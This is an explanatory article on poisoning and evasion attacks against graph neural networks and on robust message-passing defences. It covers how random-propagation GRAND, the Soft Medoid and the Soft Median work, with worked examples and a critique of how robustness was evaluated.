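# Robust message passing against graph poisoning: GRAND, RUNG and related defences

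## How a graph neural network can be attacked through its edges

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) joined by links (edges). Social networks, molecules and payment records all have this form. A GNN computes a representation of each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. Combining the neighbours' features is called message passing, or aggregation. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, notes that after k rounds of message passing, a node has taken in information from every node within k steps. An attacker who can add or delete edges, for instance by creating fake friendships in a social network, can therefore change what the model predicts about a node without touching that node's own data.

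Most experiments on such attacks use node classification on a citation graph. The nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, each paper's features record which words occur in it, and its class is its topic. The model is given the whole graph, every paper's words and a few of the topics, and predicts the rest. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) trains on 20 labelled papers for each of the seven topics in a citation graph called Cora, or 140 of its 2,708 papers.

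Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is the usual undefended baseline in robustness research. One layer of it computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right).$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds one row of numbers per node, and $H^{(0)}$ is the matrix $X$ of input features. $A$ is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge; $\tilde A = A + I$ adds a link from every node to itself; $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of the resulting degrees (numbers of links). $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of trained weights and $\sigma$ a simple nonlinear function. For a single node $i$ the same rule reads

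$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}}\, h_j^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right),$$

where the sum runs over $i$ and its neighbours. If all the degrees are equal, this is an ordinary mean followed by a trained transformation. The features play no part in the averaging weights, so a neighbour with wildly different features counts exactly as much as a similar one of the same degree. A neighbour with few links of its own counts for more. Kipf and Welling stack two such layers, so a prediction depends on neighbours and on neighbours of neighbours.

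### Five honest neighbours and three false ones

For example, suppose a node has five honest neighbours, each with a single feature, and the values are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. If we ignore the node's own value and the degree weights, aggregation is a plain mean, which here is 1.0.

Now the attacker connects three more neighbours from elsewhere in the graph. If all three have the value 9, the mean becomes (5 + 27)/8 = 4.0, more than three times the largest honest value. If all three have the value 2.5, the mean becomes (5 + 7.5)/8, or about 1.56. Three false neighbours with value $a$ give a mean of $(5 + 3a)/8$, which grows without bound as $a$ increases.

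The attack at 9 does far more damage but is easier to notice. At 2.5 the false neighbours lie much closer to the honest ones, yet the mean still moves outside the honest range. A shift of 0.56 changes the predicted class only if the node was already near enough to a decision boundary. A real GCN has hundreds or thousands of features and learned weights, but the simplification is fair, because *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) also treats most message passing as essentially an estimate of the mean of a node's neighbours.

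### Homophily, and the floor for a defence

Averaging over neighbours helps because papers that cite each other tend to share a topic, a tendency called homophily. In a graph with heterophily, edges mostly join nodes of different classes. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, measure homophily as the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. They get 0.804 for the citation graph Cora ML and 0.736 for Citeseer. When this share is so high, the neighbourhood average is usually a better guide to a paper's topic than the paper's own list of words.

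Kipf and Welling measured how much the edges help by comparing their graph convolutional network (GCN) with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network trained on the features alone. The MLP classified 55.1% of Cora's test papers correctly and the GCN 81.5%. On Citeseer the figures were 46.5% and 70.3%. On PubMed, a larger citation graph with only three classes, the gap was much smaller, 71.4% against 79.0%.

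The MLP baseline sets the minimum accuracy that any defence should reach. It ignores all edges, so its accuracy would not change even if an attacker rewired the entire graph. An operator who distrusts the edges can always discard them and use the MLP. A defended GNN that scores lower than the MLP under attack is therefore worse than having no graph, even if it beats an undefended GCN by a wide margin. Mujkanovic and colleagues apply this reasoning in their score for attacks on the whole graph, which counts a model's accuracy only until it falls to the MLP's.

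The MLP's accuracy is a valid floor only when the attacker changes edges alone. Changes to the features also affect the MLP, so for that case Mujkanovic and colleagues propose label propagation as the baseline, which spreads the known labels along the edges and doesn't use features. The MLP's accuracy also varies with the dataset and the labels available for training, so a fair comparison needs an MLP trained on the same split as the defence.

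Changing a small share of a graph's edges can make a GCN substantially less accurate. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, changed 5% of Citeseer's edges before training, fewer than 200 in all. The GCN's error rate rose from 28.5% to 34.6%, making it less accurate than a logistic regression on the features alone. On Cora ML, changing the same share of edges raised the error rate from 16.6% to 24.5%.

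Most of the changes in the Cora ML attack worked against homophily. About 71% inserted an edge between papers of different classes, and another 15% deleted an edge between papers of the same class. Mixing the classes does not explain all of the damage, because a simple baseline that made these two kinds of change at random, with access to every true label, raised the error on Cora ML only to 18.0%. Which edges the attacker picks also matters a great deal, and Zügner and Günnemann leave open what makes the chosen ones so harmful.

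### Poisoning and evasion

That experiment was a poisoning attack: the attacker changes the graph before anyone trains the model. In an evasion attack the change comes after training, while the model's parameters stay fixed. Following Mujkanovic and colleagues, the poisoning attacker's problem is

$$\max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A', X),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(A', X),\, y\big).$$

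$A'$ is the altered graph, $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, and $y$ the true classes. The set $\Phi(A)$ contains every graph that differs from the clean graph $A$ by at most $\Delta$ edges, the attacker's budget. The outer level of the problem searches for the graph that makes the trained model perform worst, and the inner level trains the model on that altered graph. Each candidate change therefore leads to different parameters $\theta^*$, which the attacker has to anticipate. For evasion, the outer level is the same, but the model is trained on the clean $A$, so $\theta^*$ is constant and the search no longer involves training.

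This makes evasion attacks easier to compute than poisoning attacks. Attackers commonly approach poisoning in one of two ways. They either compute an evasion attack and hope that its edges still do harm after retraining, or differentiate through the training run to find how each edge affects the final model.

Whether an attack is poisoning or evasion can decide how much harm it does. Zügner and Günnemann used their poisoning attack to modify 25% of the edges in Cora ML, then tested different combinations of graph and trained parameters. With parameters from the clean graph, accuracy was 85% on the clean graph and 83% on the altered one, so the changes were nearly harmless as an evasion attack. With parameters from the altered graph, accuracy was only 52% even on the clean graph, because the altered edges had damaged what the model learned. This does not show that evasion is weak in general,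 since those edges were chosen to spoil training and an attacker targeting a fixed model would choose others. It does show that a defence which works against one kind of attack must still be tested against the other.

Whether poisoning or evasion is more realistic depends on how people use the model. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) argue in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* that poisoning is more realistic for the citation task. The unlabelled papers are already in the graph during training, so anyone who tampers with them also tampers with the training data, and it is unrealistic to assume that the model's parameters stay fixed. Evasion is more realistic when a model is trained once and then classifies new nodes or new graphs, as a fraud detector might.

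### One node or the whole graph

A local attack is meant to change the prediction for one chosen node, while a global attack is meant to lower accuracy over the whole test set. The budget for a global attack is a share of all edges, and Mujkanovic and colleagues test budgets of up to 15%. The budget for a local attack is a share of the target's degree, and they test up to 200%, which allows twenty edge changes for a paper with ten links. In the example above, the attacker makes three edge changes at a node of degree five, a local budget of 60%. Percentages from the two settings are not comparable, since 5% of all edges is hundreds of edges on Cora, while 100% of one node's degree may be two or three.

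Changing a single edge can be enough to make a graph neural network misclassify a node. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran local attacks on Cora against nodes that a GCN had classified correctly, with a budget of one change per target. Nettack, the best-known local attack, caused errors on 29.6% of the targets as evasion and 33.5% as poisoning. A simpler heuristic, which picks edges by degree and features without gradients or a substitute model, caused errors on 13.2% and 15.5%.

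A local attacker can also target a node without changing that node's own edges. Zügner and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which change the target itself, from influencer attacks, which change other nodes. Influencer attacks are possible because a two-layer GCN's prediction for a node also depends on the neighbours of its neighbours.

Edge attacks rearrange links among existing nodes. In node injection, the attacker adds new nodes and connects them to the graph, as a spammer does by opening fresh accounts. The attacker can also choose the new nodes' features, whereas an edge attacker who wants neighbours with the value 9 has to find existing nodes with that value. Injection can happen before training (poisoning) or after it (evasion). The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) lists an injection attack called NIPA under poisoning, while *TDGIA* (2021) reports that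 the KDD Cup 2020 competition posed injection as an evasion problem and drew hundreds of submissions. A defence that withstands rewired edges may still fail against injected nodes.

### Transfer and adaptive attacks

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the harmful edges against one model, typically an undefended GCN, and applies them to another. This suits an attacker who has the data but not the model, which Ngo and colleagues call the gray-box setting. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the same data and hopes that the real model shares its weaknesses. An adaptive attack targets the defended model itself, using knowledge of its defence. For example, if a defence drops edges between papers with no words in common, an adaptive attacker picks only edges that pass the filter, whereas a transfer attacker may waste the budget on edges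 that the filter removes.

Real attackers seldom have such complete knowledge, so transfer results have practical meaning, but they are weak evidence of robustness. Any attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, since a better attack might lower its accuracy further, and an attack that ignores the defence tends to give a loose bound. Adaptive attacks have shown that many published defences are less robust than first reported.

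### Nettack, Metattack, PGD and PR-BCD

An attacker who changes a graph's edges has too many possible combinations to try them all. In Cora, the 2,708 nodes form about 3.7 million pairs, and the attacker can flip any of them between linked and unlinked. Each flip is also all-or-nothing, so the attacker can't directly use the small continuous steps that work for images. The four attacks that recur in this literature handle these difficulties in different ways.

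Nettack, from Zügner and colleagues, is a local attack that changes edges, features or both. It uses a two-layer GCN without the nonlinearity as a surrogate, so that the output can be recomputed quickly after each change. It scores each permitted change by how far it would raise the highest-scoring wrong class above the target node's current class, makes the best change, and repeats until the budget runs out. It also rejects changes that would visibly alter the degree distribution. Mujkanovic and colleagues omit that restriction from their tests, partly because Zügner and Günnemann had found that it hardly weakens an attack.

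Metattack, the global poisoning attack of Zügner and Günnemann, produced the Citeseer result above. It treats the graph as a hyperparameter and computes the gradient of the attacker's loss through the full training of a surrogate model, which takes 100 steps in their experiments. It then flips the edge with the highest gradient-based score, retrains the surrogate, and repeats. The attacker does not know the classes of the unlabelled nodes, so the strongest version uses the surrogate's predictions instead.

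Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, brought projected gradient descent (PGD) to edges. They replace each yes-or-no flip by a number between 0 and 1 and collect these numbers in a vector $s$, one entry per pair of nodes. Each step is

$$s^{(t)} = \Pi_{\mathcal S}\left[s^{(t-1)} - \eta_t \nabla f\big(s^{(t-1)}\big)\right], \qquad \mathcal S = \Big\{s \in [0,1]^n : \textstyle\sum_i s_i \le \Delta\Big\},$$

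where $f$ is a loss that falls as the attack gets stronger, $\eta_t$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{\mathcal S}$ moves the result back to the nearest point within the budget. At the end the entries serve as probabilities. The algorithm draws a number of random sets of flips from them and keeps the most damaging set that respects the budget. PGD in this form is an evasion attack, with fixed parameters; Mujkanovic and colleagues apply the same steps to gradients taken through training and call the resulting poisoning attack Meta-PGD.

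PGD needs a number for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows quadratically with the number of nodes. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) estimate that such an attack on PubMed, which has fewer than 20,000 nodes, takes around 20 gigabytes. They propose projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which works on a random block of pairs at a time, keeps the promising ones and redraws the rest, so that memory grows with the size of the block. They used it to run global evasion attacks on graphs of up to 2.5 million nodes.

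They also found a flaw in the loss that many earlier global attacks used. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, rewards the attacker for making wrong predictions even more wrong, so these attacks use much of their edge budget on nodes that are already misclassified. A loss based on the margin between the true class and its closest rival, flattened at both ends, directs the attack to nodes that are close to being misclassified. A defence may therefore have looked strong against the older loss only because the attack wasted its edge changes. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) extends PR-BCD to poisoning by combining it with the principle behind Meta-PGD.

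### The datasets

Nearly all the evidence on defences comes from a few small citation graphs, and their names are less reliable than they look.

| Graph, as used by | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, Kipf and Welling | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 |
| Cora ML, Zügner and Günnemann | 2,810 | 7,981 | 2,879 | 7 |
| Cora ML, Mujkanovic and colleagues | 2,485 | 5,069 | 1,433 | 7 |
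| Citeseer, Kipf and Welling | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 |
| Citeseer, Zügner and Günnemann | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3,703 | 6 |
| Citeseer, Mujkanovic and colleagues | 2,110 | 3,668 | 3,703 | 6 |

Part of the variation arises because Zügner and Günnemann keep only the largest connected piece of each graph. That does not explain the difference between the two datasets called Cora ML, which have different numbers of features. The one in Mujkanovic and colleagues has the same 1,433 features as the original Cora and slightly fewer nodes than it, so it is probably the largest connected piece of Cora under another name. A 5% budget is about 400 edges on one "Cora ML" and about 250 on the other, so accuracies from the two should not be ranked together.

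The large graph used in this literature is ogbn-arxiv, a citation network from the Open Graph Benchmark with about 169,000 papers. Its full adjacency matrix would have nearly 29 billion entries, too many for plain PGD. Most defences do not scale to this graph either.

### Two models called GRAND

Two unrelated models share the name GRAND. The Graph Random Neural Network of Feng and colleagues (2020), here called random-propagation GRAND, blanks out the features of randomly chosen nodes during training and spreads the rest through the graph before classification. The Graph Neural Diffusion model of Chamberlain and colleagues (2021), here called diffusion GRAND, treats message passing as a diffusion process described by a differential equation. When Mujkanovic and colleagues or Hou and colleagues discuss "GRAND" as an existing defence, they mean random-propagation GRAND, so their findings about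 it are not evidence for or against diffusion GRAND.

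## Graph Random Neural Network: random propagation and consistent predictions

A GCN averages the same neighbours with the same weights in every round of training, so it can come to depend heavily on a few of them. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Random Neural Networks*, try to weaken that dependence with random-propagation GRAND, which hides the features of a random half of the nodes in each round. Besides robustness, they wanted the model to learn from very few labels without memorising them, and to draw on distant nodes without making all representations alike. Mujkanovic and colleagues accordingly class it as an improvement to training, whereas many other defences repair the graph or reweight its edges.

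### Random propagation

Each training round begins with a step called DropNode. For every node $i$ the model draws a number $\epsilon_i$, which is 0 with probability $\delta$ and 1 otherwise, and replaces the node's features $X_i$ by

$$\tilde X_i = \frac{\epsilon_i}{1-\delta}\, X_i .$$

A node that draws 0 loses all its features for that round but keeps its links, so other nodes' features still pass through it. Dividing the surviving features by $1-\delta$ keeps the expected value of node $i$'s features at $X_i$. Feng and colleagues set $\delta = 0.5$, so on average half the nodes lose their features and the features of the others double.

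The model then spreads the surviving features through the graph. Let $\hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$ be the averaging matrix of the GCN, so that multiplying by it $k$ times carries features up to $k$ steps. Random-propagation GRAND takes the mean of the results for every $k$, or order, from 0 to $K$:

$$\bar X = \bar A \tilde X, \qquad \bar A = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\hat A^k .$$

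The order-0 term is the node's own features, which an attacker who only alters edges cannot change. Their coefficient is at least $1/(K+1)$. The best $K$ on clean graphs was 8 for Cora, 5 for PubMed and 2 for Citeseer, so this minimum is 1/9 on Cora and 1/3 on Citeseer.

This step has no trained weights, whereas a GCN needs another trained layer to reach one step further in the graph. As Feng and colleagues stacked more layers, the GCN's accuracy on Cora fell from about 75% to 20%, while GRAND's accuracy rose with more propagation steps.

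A model can still learn with half the nodes blank because of homophily. In a citation graph, if a paper's features are missing, the papers it cites or that cite it carry much the same information. To check this, Feng and colleagues trained an ordinary GCN on features that had gone through random propagation. With half the nodes blank, its accuracy on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed fell by less than 3%. On a graph with heterophily, the neighbours would be poor substitutes, and the method may not work.

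### Several copies and one classifier

The model repeats random propagation $S$ times per round with fresh random draws, which yields $S$ different versions of every node's features. $S$ is 4 on Cora and PubMed and 2 on Citeseer. A single two-layer MLP classifies all the versions. Let $\tilde Z_i^{(s)}$ be the class probabilities it gives node $i$ in version $s$. The labelled nodes contribute the usual cross-entropy, averaged over the versions:

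$$\mathcal L_{\text{sup}} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\ \sum_{i\ \text{labelled}} Y_i \cdot \log \tilde Z_i^{(s)},$$

where $Y_i$ has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. On Cora this loss covers only about one paper in twenty. A second loss, the consistency loss, covers all of them. It needs no labels, because it only asks the model to give the same node similar predictions in every version.

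To compute it, the model first averages a node's predictions, $\bar Z_i = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \tilde Z_i^{(s)}$. It then sharpens the average with a temperature $T$ between 0 and 1,

$$\bar Z'_{ic} = \frac{\bar Z_{ic}^{1/T}}{\sum_{c'} \bar Z_{ic'}^{1/T}},$$

and penalises each version's squared distance from the result:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{i}\left\lVert \bar Z'_i - \tilde Z_i^{(s)}\right\rVert^2 .$$

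The total loss is $\mathcal L_{\text{sup}} + \lambda \mathcal L_{\text{con}}$, with $\lambda$ between 0.7 and 1 in the main experiments.

Suppose there are two classes, and the model gives two versions of a node the probabilities (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5). The average is (0.6, 0.4). Sharpening changes this to (0.69, 0.31) with $T = 0.5$, the value for Cora, and to (0.88, 0.12) with $T = 0.2$, the value for PubMed. Training then moves both predictions towards the sharpened target. Without sharpening, the target would be the plain average, which tends to be less certain than the individual predictions, and the model would learn to make less confident predictions.

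Sharpening makes the model's predictions more confident without using the true labels. If false edges lead the model to predict the wrong class for most versions of a node, the sharpened target gives that class an even higher probability.

Feng and colleagues removed the components in turn and measured accuracy on clean graphs, in per cent:

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-propagation GRAND | 85.4 | 75.4 | 82.7 |
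| One version per round ($S=1$) | 84.7 | 74.8 | 81.0 |
| No sharpening ($T=1$) | 84.6 | 72.2 | 81.6 |
| No consistency loss | 84.4 | 73.1 | 80.9 |
| No consistency loss and no DropNode | 83.2 | 70.3 | 78.5 |
| GCN | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 |

On Citeseer, the model performs worse with an unsharpened consistency loss than with no consistency loss. With both DropNode and the consistency loss removed, the model is a fixed average followed by an MLP. This reduced model matches the GCN on Citeseer, so the full model's advantage there comes from how it is trained. On Cora, the fixed average accounts for 1.7 of the 3.9 points by which the full model beats the GCN.

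Training takes a fair amount of computation. On Cora, it uses four versions with eight steps each, so every round requires 32 multiplications by $\hat A$, compared with two in a two-layer GCN. A successor, *GRAND+* (2022), adapts the method to large graphs and uses a consistency loss that accounts for the model's confidence.

### At inference, a fixed average

The random dropping stops once training ends. To classify nodes, the model propagates everyone's full features and applies the MLP once:

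$$Z = f_{\text{MLP}}\left(\bar A X\right).$$

An evasion attacker therefore faces a fixed weighted mean, just as with a GCN. The earlier example had five honest neighbours with values around 1 and three false ones with the value 9, and here we consider only the plain mean over neighbours. If the false edges are present during training, DropNode blanks all three false neighbours together in one version out of eight. At inference all of them count, and the mean is 4.0, the same as for an undefended model. Leaving DropNode on at inference and averaging the features over many draws would not help, because the expected value is also 4.0.

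Any protection must therefore come from what the MLP has learned. Feng and colleagues work this out for a simplified model with two classes, a single weight vector $W$, two versions per round and no sharpening. Let $z_i$ be the predicted probability of the first class for node $i$ when no features are missing. The expected consistency loss is then approximately

$$\mathbb E\left[\mathcal L_{\text{con}}\right] \approx \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_i z_i^2(1-z_i)^2 \sum_j \bar A_{ij}^2\,(X_j\cdot W)^2 .$$

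Node $j$ contributes $\bar A_{ij}(X_j \cdot W)$ to the score of node $i$, and the loss adds up the squares of these contributions. Squaring penalises relying on one node. A score of 1 from a single neighbour gives an inner sum of 1, while the same score split equally among ten neighbours gives only 0.1. Training thus favours features that many neighbours share, so an attacker who adds one or two edges controls less of the evidence. This is the best argument for expecting random-propagation GRAND to resist edge attacks.

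The same formula shows why the resistance is limited. The weights $\bar A_{ij}$ come from the graph, including its false edges, and training cannot change them. Training can change only $W$, which all nodes share, so it cannot reduce one false neighbour's influence without affecting the genuine neighbours. A genuine neighbour with unusual features also incurs the same penalty as a false neighbour with those features.

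In the example, with $W = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the sum of squared contributions is 0.20 for the five honest neighbours. Adding three false neighbours at 9 raises it to 3.88, while adding three at 2.5 raises it only to 0.37. The consistency loss therefore responds far more strongly to the conspicuous attack than to the subtle one. The factor $z_i^2(1-z_i)^2$ further weakens this response for nodes with confident predictions. It falls from 0.0625 at $z_i = 0.5$ to about 0.0001 at $z_i = 0.99$, so a node with a confident but wrong prediction caused by the attack adds almost nothing to the loss.

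The model also does not limit how far a false neighbour can move the average. The contribution $\bar A_{ij}X_j$ grows in proportion to the neighbour's features, and if the features are binary, the attacker can add more neighbours. Long-range propagation may also help the attacker, because with $K = 8$ a false edge can affect nodes up to eight steps away, though with small weights, while in a two-layer GCN it affects only nodes within two steps.

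DropNode blanks whole nodes, whereas ordinary dropout blanks single entries of the feature matrix. Dropout leads to a similar penalty, but one that squares each feature's contribution separately, so it does not specifically discourage reliance on a whole neighbour. The dropout penalty can be smaller than DropNode's, although Feng and colleagues state that it is always at least as large. For example, if a neighbour has two features that each contribute 1, dropout gives $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ and DropNode gives $(1+1)^2 = 4$. DropNode's penalty is larger when a neighbour's features all point to the same class. In the clean-graph tests, DropNode was 0.4 to 1.0 points more accurate than dropout.

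### The robustness test on Cora

Feng and colleagues measured clean accuracy on nine graphs but tested robustness only on Cora. They compared their model with a GCN and with a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. They altered up to 10% of the edges, either by adding edges at random or by running Metattack.

Both tests are best read as poisoning, the setting Metattack is designed for. The paper does not specify when the graph changes, but Mujkanovic and colleagues list its evaluation as poisoning only, though they note that they had to infer the setting for some papers.

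Adding 10% random edges, about 540, reduced accuracy by 7% for random-propagation GRAND, 12% for the GCN and 37% for the GAT. The paper does not specify whether these drops are in percentage points or relative to the original accuracy. The resulting accuracies would be 78% for GRAND, 70% for the GCN and 46% for the GAT if the drops are in percentage points, or 79%, 72% and 52% if they are relative. The MLP baseline, which does not use the graph, reaches 55.1% with the same number of labels. On either reading, GRAND and the GCN still benefit from the damaged graph, while the GAT would do better without it.

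This tests robustness to noise more than to attack, since the edges are not chosen to do harm. Most random edges reduce homophily. If Cora's seven classes were equally large, about six in seven random edges would join papers on different topics. Even so, the GCN's 12% fall is surprisingly large. The random class-mixing baseline in Zügner and Günnemann's poisoning experiments lowered a GCN's accuracy by only 1.4 points, at half the budget. Their graph was denser and they trained on about twice as many labels, which may explain part of the difference, but the baselines in the 2020 test may also have been unusually fragile.

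Feng and colleagues plot the accuracies under Metattack but don't give the numbers in the text. They report that random-propagation GRAND was more accurate than both baselines at every budget and that the gap widened as the budget grew.

They did not compute the attack against their own model. They used the public Metattack code with its original settings, and that code attacks essentially the same surrogate as Nettack:

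$$f(A, X) = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\hat A^2 X W\right).$$

The false edges were therefore transferred from this surrogate to all three models, but the surrogate resembles the GCN far more than random-propagation GRAND. It propagates features exactly two steps, whereas random-propagation GRAND averages over every distance from zero to as many as eight steps and trains with a consistency loss that the surrogate lacks. Some of the widening gap may reflect this mismatch rather than real robustness. An attacker who knew about the defence could instead differentiate through $\bar A$ and the consistency loss.

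The tuning also favoured random-propagation GRAND. Feng and colleagues found its accuracy under Metattack sensitive to $K$, so they searched for the best $K$ between 5 and 8 at each attack budget. For random edges they kept $K$ at 5. They list one fixed configuration for each baseline. Retuning $K$ is legitimate under poisoning, because a defender trains on the altered graph and can check accuracy on held-out labels, but a fair comparison would also retune the GCN at each budget.

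In the same tests, GRAND with random propagation but no consistency loss also beat the GCN and the GAT under both kinds of change, so the loss is not essential to the advantage. Feng and colleagues credit random propagation, but they did not test a version without DropNode here. The fixed average over several propagation orders, which keeps a share of each node's own features, might alone account for much of the benefit.

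Both tests also mostly add edges. The random test only adds them, and about 80% of Metattack's changes on Cora ML in Zügner and Günnemann were insertions. An attacker who mainly deletes edges would pose a different problem, because deletions remove the redundancy that random propagation relies on.

In 2020, it was not unusual to test a model's robustness without computing attacks against the model itself. Two of the three NeurIPS reviewers of *Graph Random Neural Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs* (2020) counted robustness to attacks among the paper's strengths, and none asked for such an attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues later ran attacks of this kind and found that random-propagation GRAND kept some of its robustness, though less than the original test had suggested.

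## Soft Medoid and Soft Median: replacing the mean with a robust average

Random-propagation GRAND changes how a model learns, but it still takes a weighted mean of the neighbours when it classifies a node. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) replaces that mean with a robust average. It treats a node's neighbours as a sample from which each layer estimates a typical value. An inserted edge adds a data point to the sample, and a harmful edge usually adds an outlier. Statisticians have studied estimates that tolerate outliers since the 1960s, and the paper adapts one for GNNs.

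They tested what an attack does to such a sample by using Nettack to add edges to one node after training (evasion), then plotting the representations entering its last aggregation step. The false neighbours formed a tight cluster away from the genuine ones. Once the false neighbours made up about 25% of the inputs, the mean lay outside the region spanned by the genuine neighbours.

### Median, medoid and breakdown point

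The median of a list of numbers is the middle one in order of size, or the midpoint of the middle two. A neighbour's representation is a vector, and vectors have no such order. The dimension-wise median gets round this by taking the median of each coordinate separately. The medoid is instead the data point with the smallest total distance to all the others:

$$t_{\text{medoid}}(X) = \arg\min_{y \in X} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert x_j - y \rVert .$$

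The breakdown point measures how much contamination an estimate tolerates. It is the smallest share of the data that an adversary must replace in order to move the estimate arbitrarily far:

$$\epsilon^*(t, X) = \min_{1 \le m \le n}\left\{\frac{m}{n} : \sup_{\tilde X} \lVert t(X) - t(\tilde X)\rVert = \infty\right\},$$

where $\tilde X$ is the sample after the adversary has replaced $m$ of its $n$ points. For the mean, $m = 1$ is enough, since a single false value can move it as far as the attacker likes. Its breakdown point is therefore $1/n$, which approaches zero for large samples.

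The median and the medoid tolerate any number of outliers short of half. As long as most values are genuine, the middle value stays among them, however far away the outliers are. No estimate that shifts along with the data can tolerate more, because once false points are the majority, nothing in the sample marks them as false. An edge attacker adds points instead of replacing them, but the condition is much the same, and the estimate stays reliable as long as there are fewer false neighbours than genuine ones.

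### The Soft Medoid

The medoid works badly inside a neural network. It passes on one neighbour and discards the rest, so most of the information in the neighbourhood is lost, and during training only the selected neighbour receives a gradient. Geisler and colleagues therefore use a weighted average in which central points count for more:

$$t_{\text{SM}}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i x_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j}\lVert x_j - x_i\rVert\right)}{\sum_{q}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j}\lVert x_j - x_q\rVert\right)} .$$

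In the Soft Medoid, the temperature $T$ sets how sharply the weights fall with distance. As $T$ approaches 0, all the weight goes to the medoid, and as $T$ approaches infinity, the weights become equal and the result is the mean. In a GNN, a further step multiplies each weight $s_i$ by the usual edge weight and rescales the total.

The breakdown point is one half at every finite temperature, even a high one at which the Soft Medoid is almost the mean. To see why, put all the honest points at zero and all the false ones at distance $p$. The weight of a false point relative to an honest one is then

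$$\exp\left(-\frac{(n_{\text{honest}} - n_{\text{false}})\,p}{T}\right).$$

If the honest points are in the majority, a false point's weight falls exponentially as $p$ grows, while its value grows only in proportion to $p$, so the product of the two goes to zero. If the false points are in the majority, the sign in the exponent flips and they take nearly all the weight.

With edge weights, the estimate is robust only if the false neighbours hold less than half of the total weight. A GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few links, so even a minority of false neighbours can break the estimate if they have few enough links.

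### The Soft Median

The Soft Medoid uses the distance between every pair of neighbours. A node with 1,000 neighbours requires about half a million distances, so the 2020 implementation keeps only the 64 neighbours with the largest edge weights, or 32 on PubMed. Even so, one round of training on Cora ML took 41 milliseconds, compared with 5 for a GCN.

The Soft Median, which Geisler and colleagues introduced in their 2021 work on large graphs, measures each neighbour's distance to a single point, the dimension-wise median $\bar x$:

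$$t_{\text{SMed}}(X) = \sum_{i} s_i x_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert \bar x - x_i\rVert / (T\sqrt{d})\right)}{\sum_q \exp\left(-\lVert \bar x - x_q\rVert / (T\sqrt{d})\right)},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The 1,000 neighbours now require 1,000 distances. As $T$ approaches 0 the result is the neighbour closest to the dimension-wise median, and as $T$ grows it is again the mean. The breakdown point is still one half.

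### The running example: near outliers do more harm

The honest neighbours have the values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the attacker adds three more with the value 9. The median of all eight is the midpoint of 1.1 and 1.2, or 1.15. With $T = 1$ and one coordinate, the Soft Median's weights are proportional to $\exp(-|x - 1.15|)$. This expression is between 0.70 and 0.95 for each honest neighbour and $\exp(-7.85)$, or about 0.0004, for each neighbour at 9, so the weighted average is 1.02.

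If the false neighbours are at 2.5, the median is still 1.15, but each false neighbour now has a weight of $\exp(-1.35)$, about 0.26. Together they have 15% of the total weight, and the weighted average is 1.25.

| Aggregation | No attack | Three at 9 | Three at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.56 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Soft Median, $T = 1$ | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.25 |
| Soft Median, $T = 0.2$ | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
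| Soft Medoid, $T = 1$ | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.13 |

The extreme attack does far more damage to the mean than the moderate attack does. The order is reversed for the Soft Median at $T = 1$, where the moderate attack moves the estimate about fourteen times as far as the extreme one and takes it just outside the honest range. The three false neighbours do the most damage at around 2.25. Closer in, they differ too little from the honest values to move the estimate far, and further out, their weight falls faster than their value rises.

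Lowering the temperature helps, but it also moves the most damaging position inwards. At $T = 0.2$ that position is about 1.35, where false neighbours are hard to tell from genuine ones, and the estimate reaches 1.15. At a very high temperature, distant false neighbours can shift the estimate a long way. At $T = 100$, three of them at about 100 move it to 19, even though the breakdown point is still one half. Geisler and colleagues prove that the error stays finite, but they don't derive how large it can be.

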